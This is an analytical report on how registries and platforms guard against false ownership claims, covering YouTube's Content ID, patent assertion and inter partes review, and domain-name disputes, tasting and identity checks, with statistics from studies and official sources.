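Researchers can measure Content ID's errors by testing it with material whose legal status they already know. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune* by uploading several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. Their public abstract reports a 45 percent rate of over-enforcement, where Content ID flagged videos it should have left alone, and the same rate of under-enforcement. They blame the wrongful flags on "copyright trolls", people who claim works they don't own, and describe the matching technology as advanced. They also found that Content ID ignores differences in copyright between countries.

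The audit's 45 percent rate and YouTube's 0.35 percent are compatible because they measure different things. The audit's rate appears to describe what happens to a video that nobody should claim, while YouTube's figures cover all claims.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 uploads contain music that a partner owns and 10 contain music that is free to use. At the audit's rates, Content ID would make about 545 correct claims and 4 or 5 wrong ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its claims would be wrong. Yet a musician who uploads only public-domain works would face a wrong claim on almost half of them.

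### Who gets access

YouTube gives Content ID to film studios, record labels, collecting societies and firms that manage rights for others. YouTube had 7,626 such partners in 2025. Everyone else can request removals through the public web form. Several million channels also have the Copyright Match Tool, which finds likely copies but leaves the owner to request each removal.

YouTube says that restricting access to Content ID gives each owner a suitable tool and acts as a safeguard. A false request through the public web form affects one video or a handful, while one bad Content ID reference file can affect thousands. The public form also attracts a higher rate of false claims. In the second half of 2023, YouTube's reviewers judged that 6.17 percent of requests made through it rested on a probable false claim of ownership, compared with 0.96 percent for the Copyright Match Tool and zero for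 a restricted form for businesses.

These numbers are a good reason not to open Content ID to everyone. They are weaker evidence that YouTube's screening works, since the companies it approves may have less reason to lie anyway. They also count only the lies that reviewers caught, and they cover removal requests, not Content ID claims.

The volume matters as well. The 6.17 percent comes to about 94,000 false requests in six months, while uploaders overturned some 2.9 million Content ID claims in the same period. Many of those claims must have come from careless reference files, so Wolters Kluwer's commentary goes too far in calling them abusive, though a careless claim takes an uploader's income just as a dishonest one does.

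Small rightsholders complain that the restriction leaves them unable to protect their work. Edgar Rueda, the manager of Samuray, could not look up who was claiming his artists' songs because he had no access to Content ID. In 2020 the jazz composer Maria Schneider sued YouTube, arguing that it expects ordinary creators to police their own copyrights without giving them the means. Her co-plaintiff, a company called Pirate Monitor, left the case after YouTube accused it of using deception to get into Content ID, an accusation that supported YouTube's case for restricting access. Schneider dropped the suit in 2023, shortly before trial. Bechtold and colleagues lend her complaint some support. They found that Content ID protects major labels' music better than independent labels' music, and they attribute the difference mainly to the access rules.

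YouTube serves small owners through intermediaries, and the safeguard looks weakest there. YouTube vets each intermediary but relies on it to vet its clients, even though it earns a commission on whatever they claim. Billboard's sources say that YouTube has temporarily cut off a few rights managers for making too many bad claims. That gives the others a reason to check claims, but only if bad ones come to light. Privileged access can also lead to capture, which the sale of .org illustrates better than Content ID does.

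### Faces and works withheld from AI training

In October 2025 YouTube began offering members of its Partner Program a tool called likeness detection, which searches for their faces in videos that AI may have made or altered. YouTube handles likeness claims separately from copyright claims. To enrol, a person sends a government identity document and a short video of their face.

That check establishes whose face YouTube is looking for, which is most of what the person needs to prove, whereas a singer's passport is no evidence of who owns a recording. Likeness detection also leaves the person to review each match and ask for removal, so a false match has no effect by itself. YouTube still has to judge whether a video is a deepfake, a parody or ordinary footage.

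Registries of works withheld from AI training check much less. European Union law allows copyright owners to reserve their online works from text and data mining, which includes much AI training, if they do so in a form machines can read. Many websites use robots.txt, a small file of instructions for automated visitors. Only someone who controls the site can edit the file, so an entry is good evidence that they control the site but no evidence that they created the works on it. A magazine can use the file to withhold pictures it doesn't own, but the photographers who took them can't edit it to protect their work.

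In December 2022 a reporter for the news site Ars Technica tried Have I Been Trained, a website where artists could mark images for exclusion from the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The reporter marked several images, and the website did not check the reporter's identity or rights over them. A false entry there earned the filer nothing, so people had little reason to make one. They would have much more reason if AI companies paid licence fees to whoever such a registry listed as the owner, because falsely claiming an unclaimed picture could then make money, as falsely claiming unclaimed songs did for MediaMuv.

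## Patents and patent trolls

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is much stricter than YouTube, which mostly takes a partner's word on ownership. A USPTO examiner studies each application before the office grants a patent. The patent's owner can then sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without permission, usually until 20 years after the application. The USPTO runs a benefit registry and checks claims before registering them, yet some owners still make money from patents it should have refused.

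Critics use the term "patent troll" for a firm that earns most of its money by licensing or asserting patents rather than by selling products. The neutral term is non-practicing entity (NPE). A patent assertion entity is an NPE that bought most of its patents from others.

### What an examiner can check in 19 hours

A patent application ends with numbered claims, which define what the owner may stop others from doing. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and rejects any claim that is not new or would have been obvious to a specialist. The applicant can then narrow the claims, argue against the rejection, or pay for another round of examination. An examiner spends about 19 hours on an application on average, spread over two or three years.

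In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the law professor Mark Lemley argued that such brief examination makes economic sense. At most about 2 percent of patents lead to a lawsuit, and most of the rest never earn any money. Nobody can tell in advance which patents will matter, so it is cheaper for courts to scrutinize the few that people fight over than for the patent office to scrutinize them all.

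The argument works only if the later check is thorough. Lemley himself objected that courts presume patents valid, which makes little sense if the patent office has barely examined them. The Supreme Court has since kept the presumption strong, holding in Microsoft v. i4i (2011) that a defendant must prove a patent invalid by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

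The main empirical reply to Lemley comes from Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, who used the fact that the office gives examiners less time per application with each promotion. Examiners who lost time searched less, made fewer of the rejections that take longest to write, and granted more patents. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman put these effects into a cost-benefit calculation like Lemley's and reached the opposite conclusion, that longer examination would save more in legal costs than it would add in salaries. Their estimate deserves more weight than Lemley's because they measured effects that he had to assume. Lemley's basic point still holds, though, since even twice the time would leave an examiner less than a week for each application.

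The pressure on examiners has not eased. According to Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls*, a recent Senate hearing raised the question of whether the patent office has sacrificed quality to work through its backlog.

### The arithmetic of a settlement demand

Suppose, with invented figures, that an NPE sues a company and offers to settle for $100,000. Defending the case through trial would cost $1 million, and losing it would cost another $2 million in damages. The company thinks the patent is weak and puts its chance of losing at 10 percent.

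| What the company does | 10% chance of losing | No chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fight and pay its own lawyers | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fight, with the NPE repaying its lawyers if it wins | $300,000 | $0 |

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the middle row applies. The company does better to settle even if it is certain to win, because a defence would cost more than the settlement. The quality of the patent therefore hardly affects the decision.

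The FTC's *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016) reports settlements that fit this account. It draws on confidential records that the FTC used its legal powers to obtain from 22 assertion firms. One group of these firms typically sued first and settled soon afterwards, usually for less than $300,000, which the FTC estimated was about the least it costs to defend the early stages of a case. This group brought 96 percent of the lawsuits in the study but earned about 20 percent of the revenue. The rest went to firms with large patent portfolios, which negotiated licences worth millions, often without suing.

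A firm that settles early can sue many defendants. RPX's *IP Edge Keeps Up the Pace, Goes to Trial in Q3* (2021) describes IP Edge, which followed the file-and-settle model for years. The firm added more than 150 defendants in one quarter of 2021 and did not take a case to trial until that quarter. In another campaign, over mobile apps that support the use of codes, associated plaintiffs argued that a $149,000 settlement offer should not count as nuisance value, according to RPX coverage carried by Mondaq.

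An NPE also risks less in court than a manufacturer would, because it sells no products for the defendant to countersue over. Its main risk is that a court will declare the patent invalid, which would end its campaign against every target. But the company that wins such a ruling bears the legal costs alone, and the other targets benefit for free. In response, RPX acquires patents and licences for its members, and Unified Patents challenges patents it considers weak. Both serve companies that NPEs sue, which could bias their statistics.

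### Whom these firms sue, and the case for them

*Patent Trolls* (2019), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Duke Kominers, found that non-practicing entities (NPEs) in the United States tend to sue companies with a lot of cash, including cash from a line of business unrelated to the patent. They were also more likely to sue companies busy with unrelated lawsuits. Suits by operating companies did not follow cash in the same way. These patterns suggest that NPEs do not choose targets mainly by how close their products come to the patented inventions. Companies that had to pay an NPE later spent less on research than companies whose cases were dismissed.

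Any sensible plaintiff prefers a defendant who can pay, so targeting companies with cash does not by itself prove that the claims are bad. The comparison with operating companies and the finding about unrelated income are stronger evidence, since the merits of the patents don't obviously explain either.

Defenders of patent assertion describe it as a market that serves inventors. An inventor with a good patent faces the same legal costs as a defendant, and a large company can ignore her letters if it knows she cannot afford to sue. A firm that buys the patent pays her now and takes on the lawsuit. The Council for Innovation Promotion, a group that lobbies for patent owners, also argues in its *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) that investors deciding whether to back a start-up count on its patents still having buyers if it fails.

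There is evidence that non-practicing entities (NPEs) both help and harm innovation. David Abrams, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues used NPEs' own records in *The Patent Troll: Benign Middleman or Stick-Up Artist?* (2019). They found that NPEs buy mostly from small firms, and choose patents that are peripheral to the seller's business and likely to end up in court. Later innovation fell in the fields where NPEs had bought patents. In their model, NPEs encourage the original inventors but discourage those who build on the inventions, and the net effect depends on how many of the infringers are innovators themselves.

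### Fee-shifting, two rulings and the state laws

American patent law lets a judge order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees in "exceptional" cases. Until 2014, a defendant seeking fees usually had to show either misconduct or a claim that was both baseless and brought in bad faith. The Supreme Court relaxed that standard in Octane Fitness v. ICON, so a case now only has to stand out from others for its weakness or for the way the loser litigated it. Judges granted more fee requests afterwards.

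Even if every winning defendant recovered its costs, as in the last row of the table, the company with a 10 percent chance of losing would still settle. Fighting would be the better choice only if that chance were below about 3 percent. Actual awards are much less certain, and can be small beside the income from a campaign. One plaintiff in the mobile-app campaign appealed an award of $117,000 to the television maker Vizio, less than a single settlement at $149,000.

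Awards are also hard to collect, because many NPEs put each patent in a separate company with no other assets. Hearings in Delaware in 2022 showed that one such company belonged on paper to a man who ran a food truck.

Alice v. CLS Bank, also from 2014, probably did more, because it made some defences much cheaper. The Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer is not patentable. Judges could then throw out many weak software patents at the start of a case, before the expensive exchange of documents. An appeals ruling, Berkheimer v. HP (2018), made early dismissal harder by treating part of the test as a question of fact. Since September 2025, the USPTO has also signalled that it will be more lenient toward such patents, according to the *Post-Grant Report* by Fish & Richardson, a law firm that handles patent cases.

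In TC Heartland v. Kraft (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that an American company can be sued for patent infringement only where it is incorporated, or where it has infringed and has an established place of business. The year before, more than a third of all patent suits had gone to the rural Eastern District of Texas. Filings there fell sharply after the ruling, and plaintiffs moved to Delaware and to another Texas court in Waco. But by the third quarter of 2026, East Texas again had 34.3 percent of all patent suits, and 53.7 percent of those filed by non-practicing entities (NPEs), according to Unified Patents' *Reports*. Foreign manufacturers and companies with local offices can still be sued there.

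In April 2022, Judge Colm Connolly in Delaware ordered plaintiffs to disclose who was funding their cases. Using data from Unified Patents, Korok Ray's team at Texas A&M University found that Delaware's share of patent suits fell from 22.2 percent in 2017–2020 to 11.1 percent in 2025, while the share in East Texas, which has no such rule, rose.

MPHJ Technology, a patent assertion firm, sent letters to more than 16,000 small businesses, asking for about $1,000 per employee because they scanned documents to email. Vermont passed the first law against bad-faith patent demands in 2013, and more than 30 states followed. These laws typically let recipients sue over vague or deceptive letters, and some let a judge order the patent owner to post a bond. The bond sets money aside before the case ends, so a recipient who wins can collect even if the patent owner is a shell company with no assets.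 A federal court in Idaho set a bond at $8 million.

In *Patent Trolls and Startup Employment* (2019), Ian Appel, Joan Farre-Mensa and Elena Simintzi use the different dates on which states passed these laws to estimate that the laws raised employment at high-tech start-ups by 4.4 percent. That is a substantial effect, given that federal courts let states punish a patent owner only if its claims are objectively baseless. The FTC also found little sign that the firms it studied made much money from demand letters without suing. The laws may have worked partly by discouraging the crudest campaigns against businesses too small to hire a patent lawyer.

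### Inter partes review

Congress created a cheaper way to challenge patents, called inter partes review, in the America Invents Act of 2011. Since September 2012, anyone but the owner has been able to ask the patent office to cancel claims of a granted patent on the basis of earlier patents and publications. The petitioner first has to show a reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one claim. If the office opens a review, judges of its Patent Trial and Appeal Board hear both sides and normally decide within a year. To win, the petitioner needs only to show that a claim is more likely than not invalid.

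A review costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which may still be more than the settlement. But if the NPE in the example expects to collect another $4 million from other companies, a company that looks ready to file a petition puts all of that money at risk. That gives the NPE good reason to drop or lower its demand. The other companies may gain nothing, however, because the NPE can settle with the challenger before the judges reach a decision.

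Petitioners who reach a final decision usually win. According to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026), the Patent Trial and Appeal Board issued 244 final decisions between October 2025 and March 2026. It found every claim at issue unpatentable in 149 of them, or 61 percent, and upheld every claim in 49. These results are weak evidence about patents in general, because challengers pick the weak ones and the office had already screened the petitions. They do show that patents that passed examination often fail a second, better-funded review.

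### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

By law, the USPTO's director can refuse to open a review even when the petition is strong. From 2012 the director left the decision to panels of the board's judges. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* reports that in February 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited discretionary denials, which are refusals for reasons other than the strength of the petition. In March she took over those denials herself and added new grounds for them, including "settled expectations", which protects patents that have been in force for years. By RPX's count, the share of reviews opened fell from 68 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 23 percent in the third.

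Her successor, John Squires, went further, and from October 20, 2025 he personally decided whether to open each review, on the merits as well as on discretionary grounds. *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy, and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges* (Carrano, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant departure from the practice since 2012.

Fish & Richardson reports the overall fall as 68 percent in fiscal 2024 to 42 percent partway through fiscal 2026. The office counts in two ways, by petition and by patent, and USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) give both:

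| Fiscal year (from October) | Share opened, by petition | Share opened, by patent |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 68% | 74% |
| 2025 | 50% | 53% |
| 2026, to June | 38% | 42% |

The 42 percent figure is a rate per patent, and the comparable rate for 2024 is 74 percent. The share fell by about 30 percentage points on either measure.

Weaker petitions do not explain this. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the director turned down 60 percent of the petitions he considered on discretionary grounds. The office opened reviews for 75 percent of the petitions decided on the merits or other considerations.

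The fall also reduces the loss an NPE can expect from a petition. If 61 percent of opened reviews end with every claim cancelled, a petition's chance of that result drops from about 41 percent to about 23 percent. For an NPE with $4 million still to collect, the expected loss falls from roughly $1.7 million to $0.9 million. This simplified estimate ignores settlements, but it suggests why a threat to seek review now carries less weight.

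*Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026), a memorandum to the judges, explains Squires's reasons again. Congress gave the power to open reviews to the director, a presidential appointee who answers for its use. He also wanted to end the perception that judges had an interest in opening the reviews they would then conduct, though he now writes that the perception "has no basis in fact or reality".

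The memorandum returned part of the power to panels of judges, who have again decided the merits of petitions since November 16, 2026. A new panel hears each case they open. Squires can still deny petitions at his discretion. He did so for 15 percent of them in September 2026, down from about 60 percent in June 2025, and attributes the drop to petitioners adapting to his criteria.

Opponents reply that many of them stopped filing. The office received 1,433 petitions in fiscal 2025, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025), and 395 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. These figures support their claim, so the low rate of denials in September comes from a much smaller and probably more careful group. Opponents also object to denials based on settled expectations, since a company rarely has reason to challenge a patent until its owner makes a demand.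 Petitioners have little recourse. According to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling of November 2025, In re Motorola Solutions, suggests that courts largely cannot review the director's discretion.

The Perryman Group, an economic consultancy, forecast that the extra denials would eliminate $1.7 billion in litigation savings through 2030. Unified Patents, which commissioned the study, has an interest in the result. Unified's counts of filings are more trustworthy. Its quarterly figures imply 355 petitions for inter partes review between October 2025 and June 2026, the same number the patent office reports.

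### The turn to reexamination

Many challengers moved to ex parte reexamination, an older procedure in which anyone can ask the patent office to look at a patent again. An examiner handles the case, and the requester normally takes no further part. Unlike a petitioner who loses a review, the requester can still make the same arguments in court.

Requests to reexamine patents rose by 66 percent in 2025 to a record, and reached 331 in the second quarter of 2026, one more than the previous quarterly record, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*. They fell to 198 in the third quarter, after the patent office began letting patent owners object before it decides whether to reexamine. Samsung, Apple and Unified Patents itself filed the most requests in the first half of 2026.

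The new requests replaced only about half of the lost petitions. Between January and September 2026, the office received 1,094 challenges of all kinds, compared with 1,502 in the same months of 2025. Unified Patents counted 52 examiners working on reexaminations in the third quarter, down from about 70 in 2023 and 2024, while the number of open cases more than doubled to 1,354. The reversal has therefore sent many disputed patents back to examiners who have too little time, the same problem that led to weak patents in the first place.

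### Limits on repeat challenges

In October 2025 the office also proposed to write limits on reviews into its rules. A petitioner would have to give up its main invalidity arguments in other forums. The office would normally refuse to review claims that had already survived a challenge, or that a court was likely to rule on first. USPTO (2025) argued that even very strong patents become unreliable when challengers can attack them repeatedly.

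C4IP supports this with patent office figures showing that 54 percent of petitions are among several against the same patent, and that more than 80 percent run alongside a lawsuit in which the petitioner also disputes validity. Each extra case costs the owner money, and an owner's win binds only the challenger who lost. This is a real burden on a small owner, but both percentages are what one would expect if companies mostly challenge patents after being sued. An owner who sues ten companies over one patent should expect more than one petition.

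Opponents, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that one company's failed challenge would protect the patent against everyone else. The first challenger may have missed the best prior art or hired poor lawyers, and an owner could choose a weak first opponent.

The proposal had not become a final rule by mid-October 2026. The office sent a final version to the White House for review in July, and on August 3 the National Law Review's *USPTO's PTAB Rulemaking Signals a Major Shift in IPR Practice* (2026) described it as close to publication. White House officials then held dozens of meetings with supporters and critics, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*. On October 15, McDermott's *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (2026) reported that a group supporting the rule was still urging the administration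 to finish it.

### Whether lawsuits rose

Critics of the new policy predicted more lawsuits. At first they seemed right. Patent owners filed more suits in 2025 than in any year of the past decade, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* thought the office's policies were a likely cause. The office's trial statistics do not cover lawsuits, so the detail comes from RPX and Unified Patents:

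| Period | What they counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Defendants sued by NPEs (RPX) | Up 22% |
| 2025 | Defendants sued by NPEs (RPX) | Up 18.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Defendants sued by NPEs (RPX) | Down 18% on a year earlier |
| First half of 2026 | All patent suits (Unified Patents) | Down 18.4% on a year earlier |
| Third quarter of 2026 | All patent suits (Unified Patents) | Up 15.6% on the previous quarter |

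RPX's *NPE and OpCo Filings Increased for Second Year in a Row* (2026) shows that the rise in lawsuits began in 2024, before the patent office changed course. Lawsuits then fell in early 2026, even though reviews were still much harder to get than a year earlier. They recovered in the third quarter, when NPEs filed 28 percent more suits than in the second. Unified Patents, which has a strong incentive to find harm from the policy, concluded at mid-year that the upheaval had had "little visible effect" on court litigation.

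The prediction has therefore not come true so far, though a few quarters are a short test of a policy that may lead investors to buy up older patents over several years. The number of suits may also be the wrong measure, because an NPE can demand more money without filing more suits when a defendant's threat of review weakens, and settlements are usually confidential.

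## Domain names: squatting, tasting and identity checks

A patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, but nobody examines a request for a domain name. The first person to ask for a name gets it, sometimes for less than a dollar. Domain registries began with almost no verification. Their operators have since tried arbitration, fees and identity checks, and some have measured the results.

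Each domain name involves a registry, a registrar and a registrant. The registry keeps the master list for one ending, or top-level domain. VeriSign keeps the list for .com, and Denmark has its own registry for .dk. The registrar is a retailer, such as GoDaddy, that sells names to the public, which is a different job from that of the registrars who examine land deeds. The registrant is the customer, who is also the filer. ICANN, a nonprofit body founded in 1998, accredits registrars and makes rules for .com, .org and the other generic endings, while countries mostly make the rules for their own endings.

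Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999), the registrant promises that, to their knowledge, the name infringes no one's rights, and is responsible for checking whether it does. Registries and registrars earn more by selling more names, so they have little commercial reason to question the promise.

### Squatting and the UDRP

Cybersquatting means registering a name that matches or resembles someone else's trademark, without permission, to sell it to the owner or profit from its visitors. Some squatters now use such names for fraud. In one 2025 case, a squatter used one to nearly divert $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that designed the main remedy for cybersquatting.

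That remedy is ICANN's 1999 policy, known as the UDRP, which everyone who registers a .com name accepts in the registration contract. To win, a trademark owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant registered the name and is using it in bad faith. Offering to sell the name to the trademark owner for more than it cost is evidence of bad faith. A registrant can answer that they run a real business under the name or use it for non-commercial criticism.

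The trademark owner chooses one of five approved arbitration providers, of which WIPO is the largest. For a case covering up to five names, WIPO charges $1,500 for one panelist or $4,000 for three. ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999, since amended) gave the registrant 20 days to respond and the panel 14 days to decide, normally without a hearing. The panel can cancel the name or transfer it to the owner, but it cannot award damages. The registrar then waits ten business days before acting, to give the registrant time to go to court.

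Unlike a copyright takedown notice, a UDRP complaint costs money to file and leaves the name with the registrant until the complainant has proved a case.

Complainants usually win. In the second quarter of 2025, panels transferred 94.2 percent of the 3,015 names they ruled on and cancelled another 0.7 percent, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025), written by a lawyer who has filed such complaints. These figures are a poor guide to panels' accuracy because most disputes concern obvious squatting that the registrant doesn't try to defend, and a panel that receives no response decides from the complaint alone.

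A squatter also loses very little under the UDRP. Suppose, with invented figures, that a squatter pays $10 for a name and offers it to the trademark owner for $1,000. A complaint would cost the owner $1,500 before legal fees, so buying the name is cheaper, much as it is cheaper to settle with a patent assertion firm. The offer is evidence of bad faith, but it counts only if the owner files a complaint, and if the owner wins, the squatter loses $10. In the terms of the earlier model, the UDRP lowers p, the chance that the claim stands, and leaves the penalty F close to zero.

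A trademark owner can cover many names in one complaint only if the same person holds them. Registrars have often concealed holders' identities since European data-protection rules took effect in 2018, which adds to the owner's costs. GigaLaw's *Domain Names in UDRP Cases Spike 41%* describes a single complaint that won 1,519 names in 2009, when the records were more open.

WIPO announced a record 6,282 domain name cases for 2025, compared with 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). The total was less than 2 percent above the previous record and included disputes under separate national policies. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* found that UDRP decisions across all five providers fell very slightly that year, and Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026)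 reports a 3.7 percent fall at WIPO.

In the first quarter of 2026, there were nearly 15 percent more decisions and 41 percent more disputed names than a year earlier. But two complaints, from L'Oréal and the financial company Empower, accounted for 1,242 of the 4,766 names. Without them, the number of names would have risen by about 4 percent. Like other counts of disputes, these totals don't measure how much squatting there is.

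### Reverse domain name hijacking

A trademark owner can also use the UDRP to try to take a name from someone who registered it honestly. Under ICANN's rules, this is reverse domain name hijacking when the owner acts in bad faith.

In a 2025 case over ks.com, a valuable and apparently dormant name, the panel found the complaint full of "material omissions and outright lies". The complainant had posed as companies that were defunct or had never existed, submitted a copy of the registrant's own cancelled trademark certificate, and apparently fabricated a document. In a case over watertimer.com, the panel warned that complainants risk such a finding when they fail to buy a name and then try to get it through the UDRP.

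Domain Name Wire's *2025 in review reverse domain name hijacking* (2026) reports 86 such findings in 2025 at WIPO and Forum, the second-largest provider, up from 56 in 2024 and 50 in 2023. The 2025 findings were about 1 percent of the two providers' decisions. Panels also discussed the issue more often in cases where they made no finding, so some of the increase may come from stricter panels rather than worse complaints. There were probably more than 86 abusive complaints, because a panel that hears only from the complainant will seldom discover that the complaint is dishonest.

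The finding itself is the whole penalty. Many registrants see it as a public rebuke that may discourage other improper complaints, according to GigaLaw.

WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association (ICA), which represents people who invest in domain names, convened 16 experts from both sides to review the policy. Their *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025) counts about 7,000 dismissed complaints at WIPO in 25 years, including some 500 in which the panel rebuked the complainant or its lawyer for abuse. Yet the group recommended against making losers pay. It reasoned that an award would be unenforceable without a deposit or bond, and it considered it very unfair that awards would be easier to collect from trademark owners than from squatters.

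The unfairness argument is much weaker for complaints that a panel has found abusive. Complainants could pay the provider a deposit with the filing fee and forfeit it only after such a finding, so honest complainants who lost would pay nothing extra. Some American states already let judges demand a bond from patent owners for a similar reason. The group also doubted that providers or registrars would agree to administer deposits, and this practical objection is harder to dismiss.

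The group unanimously supported adding an appeal but did not settle the details. Nominet, the .uk registry, already offers one, and parties appealed only 4 of its 237 decisions in 2024. ICANN had not begun its own review of the UDRP when the group reported in December 2025.

### Domain tasting

Until 2008, a registrar could return a newly registered generic name within five days for a full refund, which it passed on to the customer. The refund helped people who had mistyped a name, but it also made large-scale speculation free. In a practice that became known as domain tasting, a speculator could register thousands of names, put advertisements on them, watch for a few days, and keep only those whose visitors brought in more than the registration fee.

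In June 2008, registrars returned 17,668,750 names. In .com, they returned more than seven names for every one they added and kept, according to an analysis that Alan Greenberg sent to ICANN's policy council (*ICANN Announcement on Domain Tasting*, 2009).

ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* describes two steps that ICANN took against the practice. From July 2008, ICANN charged registrars 20 cents for each name they returned above a monthly allowance. The allowance was the greater of 50 names and 10 percent of the names the registrar had added and kept. From April 2009, registrars lost the registration fee, at least $6.75, on each name they returned above the same allowance.

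The middle row of the table uses invented figures for a taster that is its own registrar, tries 1,000 names in a month and keeps 10. It may return 50 of the other 990 free and has to pay for the remaining 940.

| | June 2008 | July 2008 | April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per excess return | None | $0.20 | $6.75 or more |
| Cost of trying 1,000 names and keeping 10 | $0 | $188 | $6,345 |
| Names returned, all generic endings | 17,668,750 | 2,785,605 | 58,218 |

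The 20-cent charge cut returns by 84 percent in a month. Most names a taster tries are worthless and would rarely earn 20 cents from a few days of advertising. Under the charge, the taster in the example pays $18.80 in testing costs for each name it keeps, which is still worthwhile if the good names earn enough. That probably explains why registrars still returned 2.8 million names.

The second step removed 98 percent of what was left. Once a registrar loses the fee even on names it returns, tasting has no advantage over buying.

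This is some of the clearest evidence about any safeguard in this report, because the figures are complete monthly counts from the registries and returns collapsed when the charges began. Honest registrants seem to have lost little, since registrars added and kept 2.12 million .com names in June 2008 and 2.08 million in April 2009. Because of the allowance, the charges fell almost entirely on people who returned names in bulk. Greenberg found that only 22 registrars exceeded 10 percent in April 2009, with 432 excess returns between them. ICANN did not have to judge anyone's motives, and tasters could not avoid the charges by moving from .com to .net, because the rule covered every generic ending that offered the refund.

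### Identity checks in Denmark

Denmark tried verification instead of a price. Its registry had already dealt with typosquatting, in which people register misspellings of popular names to catch careless typists. In 2010 it made rules that let it suspend or delete such names quickly, and cases fell from about 900 in 2009 to about 200 in 2011, according to *Fighting online crime is a long and tough battle* by DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk.

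The next problem was scam shops, websites that sell counterfeit goods or exist to collect credit-card details. In November 2017, an analysis for DIFO found 3,075 suspected scam shops under .dk, 6.73 percent of all active web shops there. The registry then started checking its customers' identities.

Danish registrants had to log in with the national digital identity system. For foreign registrants, DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018) describes a risk score based partly on what the registry had learned from more than 2,000 names seized by court order. Low-risk registrants could use the name at once but had to prove their identity within 30 days, while high-risk registrants had to prove it before the name went live. The registry deleted names whose holders sent no valid documents, 3,816 in all by June 2018, but never judged the content of a website.

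DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* reports that the number of suspected scam shops had fallen to 475, or 1.03 percent, by the end of March 2018. A later count found 51, after what Goldstein Report's *DK Introduces Stronger Identity Checks And Sees 3,000 Scam Sites Closed* describes as further work on foreign registrants. *We work for safety on the internet*, by Punktum dk, the company that now runs the registry, gives the same figure and says scam shops are no longer a significant problem under .dk.

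The registry has an interest in these numbers, since it commissioned the consultant who produced them. They count suspected fake shops, not proven ones. The police were obtaining court orders to seize .dk names in the same period, so the checks may not account for the whole fall. Germany's consumer advice organisation, Verbraucherzentrale, compared six European registration processes and judged Denmark's the hardest for a fake shop to get through, but its evidence of the checks' effect came from the Danish registry. Still, modest classification errors can't explain a fall of more than 98 percent, and the 3,816 deletions show that the checks removed names on a comparable scale.

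Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants* gives new Danish registrants 30 days to verify themselves, and gives foreign registrants 25 days if the registry's software selects them for a check. These checks probably catch a fake shop that needs weeks to attract customers, but still miss a fake bank page that is used for only one afternoon.

The Netherlands relies more on removing names after a report. Its registry handled roughly 5,000 reports of possible fake shops in 2025, according to SIDN's *5,000 reports about fake .nl webshops in 2025*. One security company's reports led to the removal of 333 names, which had been active for an average of 56 hours. The Dutch total counts reports rather than scam shops, so it can't be compared directly with the Danish total.

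### What attracts phishers

Registrars differ widely in their prices and checks, so researchers can study which prices and checks are associated with abuse. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study that ICANN staff coordinated, examined phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords and card numbers.

The study began with 534,000 web addresses from three lists of phishing sites, collected between August 2023 and January 2024. To find names that criminals had registered themselves, rather than honest sites they had broken into, it kept only names that were at most 90 days old when they appeared on a list and that a registry or registrar had shut down within a month. It had registrar data for 14,474 of these, sold by 31 registrars under 165 domain endings.

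The researchers then recorded 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, such as prices, payment methods, free extras, identity checks and speed of removal. To test the checks, they tried to open accounts with malformed email addresses and overlong phone numbers. They also put names such as facebook-login-page in the shopping basket, and only two registrars blocked such names.

After merging similar features and choosing the most relevant, they had 14 left. They used these in a regression on 1,066 pairs of registrar and ending, such as .top names sold by NameSilo. The model has this form:

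expected number of phishing names = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄)

Each x is a feature, and each b measures that feature's association with phishing when the other features stay the same. Adding one unit of a feature multiplies the expected number of phishing names by e^b. For discounts, b was 0.40, so each extra dollar of discount was associated with about 49 percent more phishing names (e^0.40 ≈ 1.49).

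| Feature | Phishing names |
|---|---|
| Each extra dollar of discount | 49% more |
| Each dollar off the registration price | 6.6% more |
| Software can open accounts or register names | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Strict registration restrictions | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Slower removal | Almost no difference |

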